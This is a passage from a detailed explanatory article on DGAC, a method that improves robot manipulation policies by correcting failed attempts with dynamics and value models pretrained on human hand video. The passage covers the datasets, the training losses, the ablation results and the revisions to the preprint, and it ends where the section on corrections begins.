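# DGAC: how robots correct their own failures with models learned from human video

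## The problem of learning from failure, and what was reported

Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC) is a method for improving a robot's skill at a physical task using recordings of the robot's own failed attempts. Eight researchers at ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich, Microsoft and the Munich Center for Machine Learning developed it and described it in a preprint posted in June 2026. The method uses models first trained on videos of people handling objects to search for actions that would probably have worked better than the ones the robot took. The robot then trains on those actions. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average success rate across seven real-world tasks rose from 40.0% to 81.0%.

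### Learning a task by copying

Robots like these usually start by copying people. A person carries out the task by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Each successful recording is called a demonstration. Engineers use a set of demonstrations to train a policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions based on the camera images.

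In the microwave task, one of the seven, a microwave stands on a tabletop with its door closed and a drink inside, and a blue plate lies somewhere on the centre-left of the counter. The robot, a Hello Robot Stretch 3 with a mobile base and an arm, has to open the door, take the drink out and set it upright on the plate. The drink's shape and colour and the plate's position vary between attempts, so replaying a single recorded movement won't work. The policy has to generalize from only 25 demonstrations.

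The standard way to train a policy is behavior cloning, which treats training as an ordinary prediction problem. Each demonstration provides many pairs of an observation *o* and the action *a* that the operator took at that moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as choosing a model, choosing a loss that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjusting the model's parameters until the loss is small. With squared error as the loss and π as the policy, training minimizes the average of ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖² over all the pairs. The formula has no term for whether the drink reaches the plate, so the method relies on the assumption that a policy that closely matches the operator's actions will also succeed at the task.

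Each action consists of seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the robot's wrist and one for how far the gripper has closed. The policy predicts 30 actions at a time, a short sequence called an action chunk. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) compared policies with and without chunking on simulated tasks, using scripted demonstrations that imitate human ones in being narrow, smooth and varied. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two basic tasks, while policies that committed to 25 steps at once did well.

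The usual explanation, that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong, is probably only part of why chunking helps. Park and Levine also built a policy that chose an action at every step, but from an observation up to nine steps old. It performed strongly, though not as well as the chunked policy. They suspect another reason is that a demonstrator follows a plan the current observation doesn't reveal, and a policy that starts afresh at every step cannot stick to that plan. When they made the scripted demonstrator replan at every step, the advantage of chunks shrank but did not vanish.

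### Why small errors grow

Suppose the gripper closes on the drink two centimetres too far to the left. The operator grasped the drink properly in all 25 demonstrations, so none of them shows it hanging crooked from the gripper's fingers. The policy now has to act on an image unlike anything in its training data. Its next action is likely to be worse, tilting the drink further and making the next image even less like the training data.

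Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift, a statistical term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The robot's case is troublesome because its own policy causes the shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also uses a misaligned grasp as its example and concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success at the task.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) summarizes a standard theoretical result that the errors of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length, but grow only in proportion to the length if the training data include expert actions for the states that the policy itself reaches. For example, if a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each step of a 100-step task, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake, then a mistake at step 10 leads to 90 more wrong steps and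 a mistake at step 50 leads to 50 more. On average, the policy gets about five steps wrong per attempt. If the policy could recover from each mistake at once, the average would be a tenth of a step. This is a worst case, and plenty of real mistakes are harmless. But the worst case has fifty times as many errors as the recoverable one, and the ratio increases with the length of the task.

More demonstrations would help, but Park and Levine give reasons to doubt that they would solve the problem. They trained their one-step policies on an endless stream of new simulated demonstrations, and the policies still failed, so scarcity of data was not the cause. They also trained policies that differed only in how their input numbers were scaled. These policies had nearly identical errors on demonstration data but very different success rates. A policy's error in the states it reached when it ran tracked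 success better. These results come from simulation with scripted demonstrators and may not hold in a real kitchen. Still, they agree with the theory that performance depends on what the policy does in the situations its own actions create, which can only be discovered by running it.

### What is missing from a failed attempt

A rollout is one recorded attempt by the robot under its current policy. Twenty rollouts of the microwave task will contain many of the states that the demonstrations lacked, including crooked grasps. The successful rollouts are easy to use because the policy can copy them in the same way it copied the operator.

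Failed rollouts are hard to learn from. Each one contains the images around the bad grasp, the actions that led to it and followed it, and a final label marking the attempt as a failure. Copying those actions would teach the policy to repeat the failure. The recording also doesn't show the action that would have saved the attempt, because the robot never took it.

Several existing methods roughly treat a failure as evidence against the actions in it, but this evidence is weak. The failure label covers the whole attempt, although the robot may have opened the door flawlessly and gone wrong only later. Even if someone identifies the exact chunk of actions that caused the failure, that chunk consists of 30 steps with seven numbers each, or 210 numbers. Learning that one combination of these numbers was wrong rules out almost none of the others, whereas a demonstration at the same state would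 provide all 210.

A human expert can provide the missing action. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the robot runs its own policy, an expert gives the right action for each state the robot visited, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. This addresses covariate shift directly, but it is tedious. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) judged that the labeling burden makes DAgger impractical in many applications, and had the expert watch and take over only when necessary. This reduces labeling, but someone still has to watch every attempt, notice when one is going wrong, and step in before it fails. Chen and colleagues identify this supervision as the part that scales worst.

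DGAC relies on the observation that many failed states are near misses. A gripper two centimetres to the left of the drink is in almost the same situation as one in the right place, and a modest change to the next chunk of actions could rescue the attempt. If a computer could work out that change afterwards from the recording, the failed rollout would become an example worth copying.

### The method in outline

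Judging an action the robot never took requires predicting what would have happened and deciding whether that would have been an improvement. DGAC uses a separate model for each step. A dynamics model (also called a world model) predicts the state that follows from a given state and action chunk. A value model scores how close a state is to success at the task.

Training a dynamics model normally takes a lot of robot data, which is slow and expensive to collect. Video of people using their hands is abundant, but it is hard to use because humans and robots differ in embodiment, or physical form. A human hand has five fingers and a Stretch robot has a gripper, and Gammelli and colleagues note that a robot may be unable to execute the actions in a human's demonstration. Chen and colleagues address this by reducing both human and robot actions to the same few quantities, namely wrist movement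 and how far the hand or gripper has closed.

The researchers first train a policy, a dynamics model and a value model on human video. The robot then tries simple interactions by itself, such as closing a drawer, and the researchers use these rollouts to adapt the dynamics and value models to the robot's body. For each new task, an operator records 25 demonstrations, and the policy learns to copy them. The robot then attempts the task 20 times. At states in the failed rollouts, DGAC looks up a similar state from a success, uses it to generate several candidate action chunks, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps the one whose predicted outcome has the highest value. This correction replaces the executed chunk in the training data. If DGAC finds no success similar enough, it makes no correction at that state. The policy then trains on the successes and the corrected failures, the robot makes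 another 20 attempts, and the cycle repeats once.

In the microwave task, Chen and colleagues describe corrections that avoid a collision or a wrong placement of the drink. The second round would probably reveal some failures that are rare in the first. A robot that keeps fumbling the drink inside the microwave rarely reaches the plate, so it produces few bad placements to correct until its grasp improves.

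In this loop, people still reset the scene between attempts and label each rollout as a success or a failure. They no longer watch for the moment to intervene or show the robot what it should have done.

### Two versions and two sets of numbers

Hanzhi Chen and Anran Zhang share first authorship of the preprint, and Oier Mees and Stefan Leutenegger share the senior role. They and their four co-authors posted the first version on 23 June 2026. On 24 November they posted a revision, retitled *Learning from Failure: Robot Self-Improvement via Human Videos*, that kept the headline numbers but changed two claims about the method.

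The first version called DGAC "training-free", a description the revision drops. It was true in a narrow sense, because DGAC produces corrections by querying existing models without changing their parameters. But in every round, the researchers fine-tune the dynamics and value models for 8,000 steps before the corrections and train the policy again afterward. A reader who applied the phrase to the whole system would have badly underestimated the computing involved.

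The other change is to the claim about the similarity check. DGAC applies two thresholds, one on the difference in value between the failed state and its successful counterpart, and one on how similar the two states are. The first version said that these thresholds "ensure recoverability". The revision correctly says that they do not guarantee recovery. A close match shows only that the robot once succeeded from a similar state, and the drink may now have slipped just out of reach. The robot never tries a correction before the policy trains on it, so each correction is an untested prediction. The thresholds only filter out the cases with the least evidence for a prediction.

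The project website, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), still has the old title and the phrase "training-free". It also describes the gains as achieved "without human intervention", which is true only of the corrections, because people did the resetting and labeling.

The rise from 40.0% to 81.0% is the average over all seven tasks and both robots in the study. The rise from 41.3% to 85.3% is the average over the five Stretch tasks, which the researchers used for almost all of their comparisons with other methods. The other two tasks used a Franka Panda, an arm on a fixed base. Their results started and finished somewhat lower, which brings down the seven-task average. In both pairs, the first figure is for a policy that has only copied the demonstrations, and the second is for the policy after two rounds of attempts and corrections.

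These figures count a task as a success only if the robot completes all of it. A robot that opens the microwave, takes out the drink and tips it over on the plate scores the same as one that never gets the door open, so the percentages understate how well the robot does individual stages. If a task had four independent stages that each succeeded 80% of the time, the whole task would succeed 41% of the time. To reach 85%, each stage would have to succeed 96% of the time. By this rough estimate, the improvement on the Stretch tasks is like going from one failure in every five stages to one in every twenty-five.

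## What the models learn from human video

Human video is plentiful, but it is only a series of images. Training a dynamics model also requires the action that led from each state to the next, which the video does not record. Most of the work in using human video is therefore labeling it, and the robot cannot learn anything from the video that the labels leave out.

### Where the video comes from

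Chen and colleagues drew about one million training samples from HOI4D, Arti4D and EgoDex, three datasets of first-person video showing hands at work.

*HOI4D* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a bicycle helmet carrying two depth cameras, which record colour and the distance to the surfaces in view. People wore it in 610 rooms while they handled 800 objects, producing 2.4 million frames. The tasks went beyond picking things up. For example, putting a mug in a drawer meant opening the drawer first if it was shut. To label the hands, annotators marked the wrist, fingertips and knuckles in every fifth frame, software fitted a 3D hand model to the marks and the depth measurements, and the annotators corrected the frames where the fit had failed.

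*Articulated Object Estimation in the Wild* (2025) introduced Arti4D, a much smaller dataset of 45 recordings from four scenes. The recordings contain 414 interactions between people and articulated objects, which have moving parts such as doors and drawers. Arti4D is probably more useful than its size suggests, because three of the five Stretch tasks involve a door, a lid or a drawer.

*EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three, with 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, from folding laundry to plugging in a charger, while wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset. The headset tracked 25 joints in each hand 30 times a second during recording, so nobody had to reconstruct the hand positions afterwards. Its main weakness is that it only covers tasks done at a table.

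EgoDex alone has 90 million frames, so a million samples is roughly one for every three seconds of video. Using every frame would add little because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Each sample trains all three models.

### From a hand to twenty numbers

Each label must give the wrist's position and orientation and how closed the hand is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues used a dataset's own wrist labels where it had them. For the rest (presumably Arti4D, since the other two datasets come with hand poses), they ran HaMeR, a neural network that reconstructs a 3D hand from a single image.

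DGAC takes the wrist's position from HaMeR only in the first frame, then picks 3D points around that position and follows them through the video with a separate tracker. HaMeR supplies the wrist's orientation throughout, and a smoothing filter removes the jitter. Hoque and colleagues point out that networks like HaMeR can do badly without several viewpoints and exact knowledge of where the camera is. If the estimated position jumped three centimetres between frames, a dynamics model would treat the jump as a sudden movement of the hand. Tracking avoids such jumps, but a mistake in the first frame carries through the whole clip. That constant offset is probably less harmful, since the shape of the movement stays right.

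An action has seven quantities, but the networks represent it as twenty numbers, ten for each hand. Of those ten, three describe position, six describe orientation, and one describes closure. The researchers use six numbers for orientation instead of three angles because the six change smoothly, whereas an angle jumps to −180 when a wrist turns slowly past 180 degrees. For a robot with one arm, the researchers copy its action into the second hand's slot, and the controller ignores the copy.

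The EgoDex benchmark describes the same moment with 48 numbers, because Hoque and colleagues record the 3D position of every fingertip. Chen and colleagues replace each hand's fifteen fingertip numbers with a single number for how closed the hand is. A gripper has no use for most of the fingertip detail, and dropping it makes it possible to compare a hand with a gripper.

Still, the lost detail sometimes matters for the dynamics. Suppose someone holds a bottle still and unscrews the cap with their fingertips. The wrist hardly moves and the hand stays about as closed as before, so the training data record the cap coming off but not the finger motion that caused it. A model trained on enough of these examples may learn to predict that caps come off without any hand motion.

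Force is also missing from the data. A hand resting on a sponge and a hand pressing hard on it can have the same position and closure. This matters in one of the Stretch tasks, wiping a stain off a table, because pressure determines whether the stain comes off. The model can only infer pressure from the images. The robot's own rollouts don't fix this, because the shared format has no place for force measurements.

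The human videos also show very few failures, because people are good at handling objects, and no labeling scheme could supply the missing examples. A person rarely grabs a can by its edge and has it swing loose, for instance, but DGAC needs to predict this kind of event. Chen and colleagues give this bias toward success as one reason they adapt the models on the robot's own rollouts before using them.

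### Describing the scene

A dynamics model also needs a description of the world that it can predict. Many recent models predict the next frames of video, pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues chose a more compact description made of image features and moving points.

The image features come from DINO-v3, a vision network that learned from unlabeled images. It turns the current frame into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch of the image. The points come from TAPIP3D, which tracks points on visible surfaces through 3D space over the last few moments. The two parts cover different lengths of time because a single image is enough to show which objects are in view, but motion only shows up across several frames. The set of objects in view also hardly changes from one moment to the next. In a single image, a can that has just started to slip looks almost the same as one in a firm grip,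 but the points on its surface are already moving down.

TAPIP3D needs the distance to every pixel and the position of the camera. Without the camera position, it could register a movement of the wearer's head as a movement of the table. All three datasets supply camera positions, and HOI4D and Arti4D also supply measured depth. EgoDex, by far the largest, does not, so the researchers estimated its depth with another network, DepthAnything-v3. On EgoDex, the dynamics model therefore learns from estimated rather than measured 3D geometry.

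Chen and colleagues tested whether both parts of the description are necessary. They reran the whole improvement process with different state formats and counted successes on the five Stretch tasks. Each task had 15 trials, so every percentage below is out of 75.

| State format | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Point tracks only | 51 | 68.0% |
| DINO-v3 image features only | 54 | 72.0% |
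| Image features from a video generator only | 49 | 65.3% |
| DINO-v3 features and point tracks | 64 | 85.3% |

The full format had ten more successes than the next-best format, which is about the smallest gap that would be hard to attribute to chance. The policy's inputs are image features and the wrist's recent positions, so removing the point tracks degrades only the dynamics model, the value model and the search for similar successes. If those parts did nothing useful, the success rate should not have dropped.

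The video generator's features scored five successes fewer than DINO-v3's, a gap that may be due to chance. The lower score is unexpected because video generators train on moving pictures, which should help their features predict motion. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a lack of dynamics tied to actions and to a particular body. But DINO-v3 also learned from images with no actions in them, so this can't explain the gap.

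The first version of the preprint also tested giving the models two sets of extra inputs on top of the full format. One test had 63 successes (84.0%) and the other had 59 (78.7%). Neither beat the simpler format, though neither was clearly worse.

### Other ways to label an action

In *Structured World Models from Human Videos*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) trained a dynamics model on human video before Chen and colleagues did. Their system, SWIM, represented an action as two pixels, one where the hand took hold of an object and one where the hand was shortly afterwards. They ran a hand detector, which could find both pixels automatically, on about 55,000 short clips of people in kitchens.

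Pixels have no depth, and the clips didn't record how the gripper should turn, so Mendonca and colleagues filled in both with random numbers. This works better than one might expect, because opening a drawer mostly depends on grabbing the right spot and pulling in the right direction. But the model could learn nothing from the human clips about how depth or rotation affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues' format records the wrist's whole path in 3D, which is much better suited to tipping a drink upright on a plate.

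The opposite approach is to have a network learn its own labels. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compress the difference between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers. A second network reconstructed the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers. Thirty-two numbers are too few to store a picture, so they mainly describe what moved. In video from a head-mounted camera, that is largely the wearer's own actions. Gao and colleagues call each set of 32 numbers a latent action.

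Latent actions make it possible to train on much more video because they require no headset or annotators. Gao and colleagues used 44,711 hours, nearly all of it from their own crowdsourced collection. EgoDex, which provides most of Chen and colleagues' material, makes up less than 2% of that total. However, robots can't use the 32 numbers as a command, so Gao and colleagues have to replace the part of the model that takes actions as input and fine-tune the whole model on data from the target robot.

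Chen and colleagues considered HaMeR but rejected it because it struggles when the hand is hidden or the camera moves, and it doesn't capture the rest of the body's movement. These objections are fair, but they mostly don't apply to the data Chen and colleagues used, because a headset or a team of annotators had already located the hands in two of the three datasets.

Gao and colleagues also tested how much accuracy is lost by using invented labels instead of measured hand poses. They trained models on EgoDex with different labels, fine-tuned each on a humanoid robot, and compared the predicted video with the real video, using a standard measure of pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better). The score was 19.95 without any human video, 19.92 with unlabeled human video, 20.34 with latent actions, and 20.47 with hand poses from the headset. In this test, human video helped only when it came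 with action labels. On a second set of videos, from the researchers' own laboratory, unlabeled video gave about two thirds of the benefit of latent actions. Measured hand poses scored slightly higher than latent actions on both sets, which supports Chen and colleagues' choice to use them when such measurements exist.

*CLAP* (Liu and Shorinwa, August 2026) combined the two kinds of label. Its model first learns from latent actions, which it can get from any video. Liu and Shorinwa then replace its input layer and continue training it on real gripper positions, orientations and openings, nearly the same seven quantities that DGAC uses. The finished model can take a robot's commands as input without first adapting to that robot.

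The two video models differ in how they represent motion. Gao and colleagues feed in movements relative to a recent pose, because these vary less and are easier to learn. Liu and Shorinwa found that absolute positions gave better predictions when one model had to cover many robots, because small errors in relative movements accumulate. Chen and colleagues also use absolute positions.

### How much the human video contributes

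The most direct test is to take the human video away. With none of it, Chen and colleagues' robot succeeded in 52.0% of trials after the same two rounds of improvement. With half of it the figure was 60.0%, and with all of it 85.3%. (The first version gave 58.7% for half, a difference of one trial.)

Human video helps a lot, but the gains don't show the diminishing returns that extra data usually brings. The first half of the data added six successes, which could be luck, and the second half added nineteen. Perhaps the models need some minimum variety before their predictions are good enough to choose between corrections, or perhaps one of the three figures is a fluke. Three points are too few to tell, and certainly too few to predict the effect of ten times as much video.

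To test whether the video needs to show humans, Chen and colleagues compared human video with DROID, a large collection of recordings in which people teleoperate a Franka arm. DROID has 350 hours of recordings from 564 scenes, by Gao and colleagues' count. If human video is just a cheap substitute for robot data, DROID should do better.

| First training of the policy | First training of the dynamics and value models | Successes | Success rate |
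|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | DROID | 46 | 61.3% |
| DROID | Human video | 52 | 69.3% |
| Human video | Human video | 64 | 85.3% |
| Human video | DROID | not tested | – |

DROID did worse, by 24 points from the first row to the third, but the table doesn't show that human video makes better dynamics models than robot data does. Only the step from the first row to the second changes the dynamics and value models while holding the policy fixed. The difference there is 8 points, or six successes in 75 trials, which is well within chance. The other 16 points come between the second row and the third, where only the policy changes.

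In DGAC, the policy both controls the robot and generates the candidate actions that the dynamics and value models select from. A better policy would therefore raise the success rate through both roles, even if the other two models were mediocre.

Testing a human-trained policy with DROID-trained models, the row missing from the table, would settle much of this. If the effects of the policy and the other models simply add up, this combination should score about 77%. A result near 85% would mean that the source of the dynamics and value models hardly matters once the policy is good. A result near 61% would mean that a human-trained policy is only useful with models trained on the same kind of video. The published numbers are compatible with all three results, which would lead to quite different conclusions about a method whose original title was about dynamics models.

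A second problem, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the two collections differ in more than whether a human or a robot does the work. The human videos show a pair of hands from head height, and the Stretch also has a camera on its head, but DROID's main cameras stand beside the robot. The tasks differ as well, and DROID's Franka arm is not the robot in the test. The result might therefore reflect the difference between robots and humans, or it might mostly reflect camera position. Recordings of a teleoperated robot from its own head camera would help to separate the two explanations.

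SWIM provides cleaner evidence about the dynamics model specifically. Mendonca and colleagues trained one version of their world model with human video and another without it, and apparently let both choose from grasps proposed in the same way. After about half an hour of robot data per task, a model shared across several tasks succeeded 79% of the time with human video and 19% without it. Separate models for each task succeeded 75% of the time with human video and 44% without it. They ran 25 trials on each of six tasks, so luck can't account for gaps of this size. Human video can therefore improve a dynamics model when robot data is scarce. The experiment compared human video only with no pretraining, so it doesn't show whether human video is better than an equal amount of robot video.

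DreamDojo reports little gain from adding more video. When Gao and colleagues added their 43,827 hours of crowdsourced video to EgoDex and the laboratory recordings, pixel accuracy rose by less than 0.1 decibels on each of four test sets. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the extra video might have helped more in a longer run. Pixel accuracy can also understate important errors, since a cup that ends up on the floor instead of the table occupies only a few pixels. Still, DreamDojo reports no jump like the one Chen and colleagues saw from their second half million samples.

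CLAP at first seems to contradict DGAC. Liu and Shorinwa tested a video model whose action labels came from a network trained only on video of humans. It predicted robot video far less accurately than their own models, whose error on DROID was at least 61% lower by a standard visual measure. They conclude that robot data is essential.

The two experiments measure different things, though. Liu and Shorinwa scored predictions of DROID video, where a model trained on robots has an advantage. Chen and colleagues scored task success on a Stretch, a robot that appears in neither human video nor DROID. In Liu and Shorinwa's comparison, the labeler was the part trained only on video of humans. If it mislabeled the movements of a robot arm, the predictions would be wrong even if the model had learned how objects behave.

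The results are compatible if a model learns how objects move from human video and how a particular gripper moves them from robot data. Liu and Shorinwa interpret their results in roughly this way. Chen and colleagues' system also needs robot data, about three hours of the robot's own practice before it learns any task.

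## The three models: choosing actions, predicting outcomes, scoring progress

All three models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each represents its inputs as vectors of 384 numbers. Together with the layer counts below, this implies roughly ten to a hundred million parameters per model, compared with many billions for large language models.

| | Policy | Dynamics model | Value model |
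|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Image features, wrist position, instruction | Last 15 states, a 30-step action chunk, instruction | Current state, wrist position, instruction |
| Output | A 30-step action chunk | The state at the end of the chunk | One number |
| Layers | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Training method | Flow matching | Flow matching | Squared error against the discounted outcome |

The instruction is a short text such as "close the drawer". Chen and colleagues train the three models together on human video for 250,000 steps, using four GPUs.

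During this training, the policy receives the last 15 steps of images and wrist positions. On the robot, it receives only the current step, plus an image from a gripper camera, which human video doesn't have. Dropping the history is probably sensible with 25 demonstrations per task. An operator's next movement nearly always resembles the last, so a policy that receives the recent movement can match the demonstrations well by continuing it, without learning much from the image.

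The dynamics model predicts the end of the chunk directly, without predicting each step along the way. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common approach of predicting the intermediate steps too, which takes more computation. Its dynamics model generates 25 video frames for each of three cameras, and RISE averages the value over all the frames. Training the model took about seven days on 16 high-end GPUs, and adapting it to particular tasks took three more days on eight GPUs.

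Predicting only the end of the chunk could miss a collision in the middle, but it should miss few important ones, because a drink that falls over at step 10 is still lying down at step 30. The predicted state also includes the movement of the tracked points over the preceding 15 steps, so it covers roughly the second half of the chunk.

### Flow matching

The policy and the dynamics model both must output hundreds of numbers or more in situations with several possible answers. Suppose a carton stands in front of the drink, and the operator reached around it on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. A network trained with squared error to output one chunk minimizes its expected error by predicting the average of the two paths, which runs into the carton.

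Flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, avoids this by starting from random noise and turning it into an answer gradually. To make a training example, a computer takes a real action chunk *x*, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x^τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real chunk. As τ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line between them at constant velocity *x* − ε. The network receives the mixture, τ and the robot's observations, and learns to estimate this velocity. To generate a new chunk, the computer starts from fresh noise, moves it a small distance at the estimated velocity, gets a new estimate, and repeats until τ reaches 1.

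The network can't predict the exact velocity, because many pairs of chunk and noise produce the same mixture. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026), a guide to the field, explains that training with squared error therefore makes the network predict the average velocity of all the pairs that fit the mixture. So flow matching still averages, but over fewer possibilities as the noise disappears.

A one-number version of the carton problem shows why this works. Here −1 means going left and +1 means going right, and each is equally common in the demonstrations. At τ = 0 the mixture contains no information about the clean action, so the best guess is the average, 0, which is useless. If the mixture at τ = 0.5 is 0.4, it could have come from +1 and noise of −0.2, or from −1 and noise of 1.8. Noise usually comes from a bell curve, in which −0.2 is about five times as likely as 1.8. The best guess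 for the clean action is then 0.66, and the sample moves right. By the end, practically every sample has reached −1 or +1.

In ten equal steps, a sample that starts at 0.80 first falls to 0.56 and then climbs to 1. Its path bends even though each training path was straight. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) describes this as the general case, because one velocity field has to serve all the training paths at once. A single large step from the noise would follow the first velocity estimate to 0, an action that hits the carton, so generation takes several steps.

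Chen and colleagues' networks output an estimate of the clean chunk, *x̂*, instead of the velocity. The velocity follows from it:

velocity = (*x̂* − x^τ) / (1 − τ)

This is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. In the example, it is (0.66 − 0.4) / 0.5, or about 0.53. The training loss is the squared difference between *x̂* and the real chunk or, in the dynamics model, between the predicted and real future state. The dynamics model has separate losses for image features and tracked points, and Chen and colleagues multiply the image-feature loss by 100.

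Li and He (2025) argue in *Back to Basics* that which quantity the network predicts matters a lot when the output has many dimensions, even though each quantity determines the other. Real data usually varies in only a few ways, but noise varies in every dimension, and a network that predicts velocity has to reproduce the noise. They tested this by embedding two-dimensional data in spaces of up to 512 dimensions and training a network with layers 256 units wide. In 512 dimensions, the network failed badly when it predicted noise or velocity but still worked when it predicted clean data.

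Robot actions fit this description well. A chunk contains 600 numbers (30 steps of 20 numbers each), but real wrist movements are smooth, and half of the numbers are copies when the robot has one arm. Most possible sets of 600 numbers would describe violent shaking that no operator ever produced.

Flow matching also lets DGAC generate alternatives, because different noise can lead to different action chunks from the same observation. DGAC adds variety by blending two velocity fields when it generates corrections. In the dynamics model, different noise can likewise lead to different predicted outcomes. If a loosely held drink might either slip or stay put, a model that averaged the outcomes would predict a blur of the two. Flow matching predicts one or the other, so a single prediction can be clear and plausible but wrong.

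### From an outcome to a value

The value model has an easier output, a single number, but its training data is poorer. A person labels a whole attempt as a success or a failure, and Chen and colleagues need a target for every state in it. If the attempt ends at step *T*, the target at step *t* is

V_t = γ^(T−t) · r

where *r* is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Targets therefore start close to zero and move toward 1 or −1 as the end approaches.

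The preprint gives no value for γ, so take 0.99 as an example. A state 100 steps before the end has a target of 0.37 in a successful attempt and −0.37 in a failed one. Ten steps before the end, the targets are 0.90 and −0.90. The gap between success and failure grows from 0.73 to 1.81. (With Yang and colleagues' factor of 0.995, the early targets would be 0.61 and −0.61, so the choice of γ matters.)

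The gap in the model's estimates is even narrower. While the robot is opening the microwave door, a successful attempt may look exactly like one in which the robot later drops the drink. The model then gets nearly identical images with a target of 0.37 for the success and −0.37 for the failure, and squared error pushes its estimate toward the average. If 41% of attempts succeed, about the rate of the cloned policy on the Stretch tasks, that average is −0.07. This is a fair estimate of the robot's prospects, but it gives the model little help in learning which of two ways of pulling the door is slightly better, the kind of comparison DGAC needs when it chooses among corrections.

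Chen and colleagues therefore add a temporal-difference (TD) loss when they train on robot data, following Yang and colleagues. It compares the estimate for each state with the estimate for the next one:

L_TD = (V̂_t − (r_t + γV̂_{t+1}))²

The reward r_t is zero until the last step, so before then the TD loss pushes each estimate to be slightly closer to zero than the next. This lets the model learn from other attempts that passed through similar states. Suppose the robot opened the door well but dropped the drink 100 steps later. The outcome target for the door-opening state is −0.37. But if similar states mostly led to success in other attempts, the model might estimate 0.30 for the next state, which would make the TD target about 0.30 too. Chen and colleagues give the TD loss ten times the weight of the outcome loss. If the next estimate stays fixed, the two losses balance at 0.24, so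 the door-opening state keeps a good score. The score should fall later, when the grasp goes wrong and the estimates for the following states are low.

The model trains partly on its own estimates, so its errors can spread. If it wrongly scores a crooked grasp as promising, the TD loss passes the mistake back to the states before it. The outcome targets limit this because they come from what happened.

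The best evidence for the TD loss comes from Yang and colleagues' brick-sorting task, in which a robot picks bricks off a moving conveyor and puts them in bins of the matching colour. Without the TD loss, the robot completed 7 of 20 trials instead of 14. With samples this small, the difference could conceivably be luck, but the pattern of errors makes the TD loss a more convincing explanation. The robot still picked up and placed bricks just as reliably, at 98.75%, but its sorting accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Putting a brick in the wrong bin looks like as much progress as putting it in the right one, and only the outcome of the attempt shows the difference.

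The TD loss probably adds less in DGAC than in Yang and colleagues' method, because DGAC's outcome targets already include failures. Yang and colleagues' other value loss only trains the model to estimate what fraction of the attempt has passed, so without the TD loss their value model learned nothing from failures.

### Practice on the robot

Those failures have to come from robots, because human video contains so few. Nearly every value target in human video is positive, so a value model trained only on it mostly learns to estimate how close the person is to finishing, and sees almost no examples of states that should score negative. Similarly, the dynamics model has learned what happens when soft fingers close around a handle, but not when a gripper closes on the same handle a centimetre off centre.

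The remedy is robot adaptation, the stage in which Chen and colleagues fine-tune both models on the robot's own practice. The policy stays unchanged at this stage. Each practice attempt has four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, proposes an instruction that suits the scene, such as closing a drawer.
2. An affordance model, which predicts where and how an object can be handled, finds a suitable region to touch.
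3. A planner moves the gripper to a point in that region while avoiding collisions.
4. The policy trained on human video generates the movement that follows, and the robot carries it out without checking new images along the way.

The human-trained policy could in principle do the whole movement, but it isn't precise enough about where to make contact. When closing a drawer, it may correctly move the gripper inward but send it past the drawer's edge. With the second and third steps, the robot starts from a sensible position, so the recording is more likely to show the gripper interacting with an object than moving through empty air.

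The affordance model is VidBot, which three of the DGAC researchers had helped build. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained it on video of people in kitchens, from a dataset that is not one of the three used to train the DGAC models. They reconstructed the camera's movement and the distance to objects from ordinary colour video to recover the hand's path in 3D. Given an instruction and an image with depth, VidBot first marks likely contact points and end points, then generates a path between them. DGAC uses only the contact points and lets its own policy determine the path.

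VidBot succeeded in 88.2% of trials on 13 simulated household tasks, compared with 69.2% for the next-best method. On real robots, including a Stretch 3, it succeeded in 80.0% of 55 trials. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't directly measure how well it picks contact points. The simulated comparison is more informative about that in one respect, because two of the competing methods were so poor at finding contact regions that Chen, Sun and colleagues gave them VidBot's contact predictions to make the comparison fair.

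The DGAC robot recorded about 400 successful and failed practice attempts in about three hours. The failures are probably more useful than the successes, because they show what a failed interaction looks like with a gripper. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the two models for 80,000 steps, about a third as many as they used for human video.

### What the practice adds

Chen and colleagues also tested the system without this practice, using varying amounts of human video, and the success rate was consistently lower. Even without the practice, the models are still trained on robot data, because each round of improvement includes fine-tuning on rollouts of the task. The practice therefore seems to provide something those rollouts lack. This may be quantity, since there are only 20 rollouts a round compared with 400 practice attempts, or variety, since the rollouts all come from a single task.

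The kind of practice probably matters too. Short interactions like closing a drawer mainly involve simple contacts. Pushing a drawer shut teaches the models how a gripper moves a large object that can only slide one way, but much less about keeping a sponge pressed against a table or releasing a drink that can tip in any direction. For those, the models have to rely on human video, the 25 demonstrations, and the 20 rollouts the robot makes in each round.

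## How a failed action is corrected

DGAC processes the recordings of failed attempts after the robot has finished all 20. A policy that succeeds 41% of the time will fail about 12 of the first 20 attempts.

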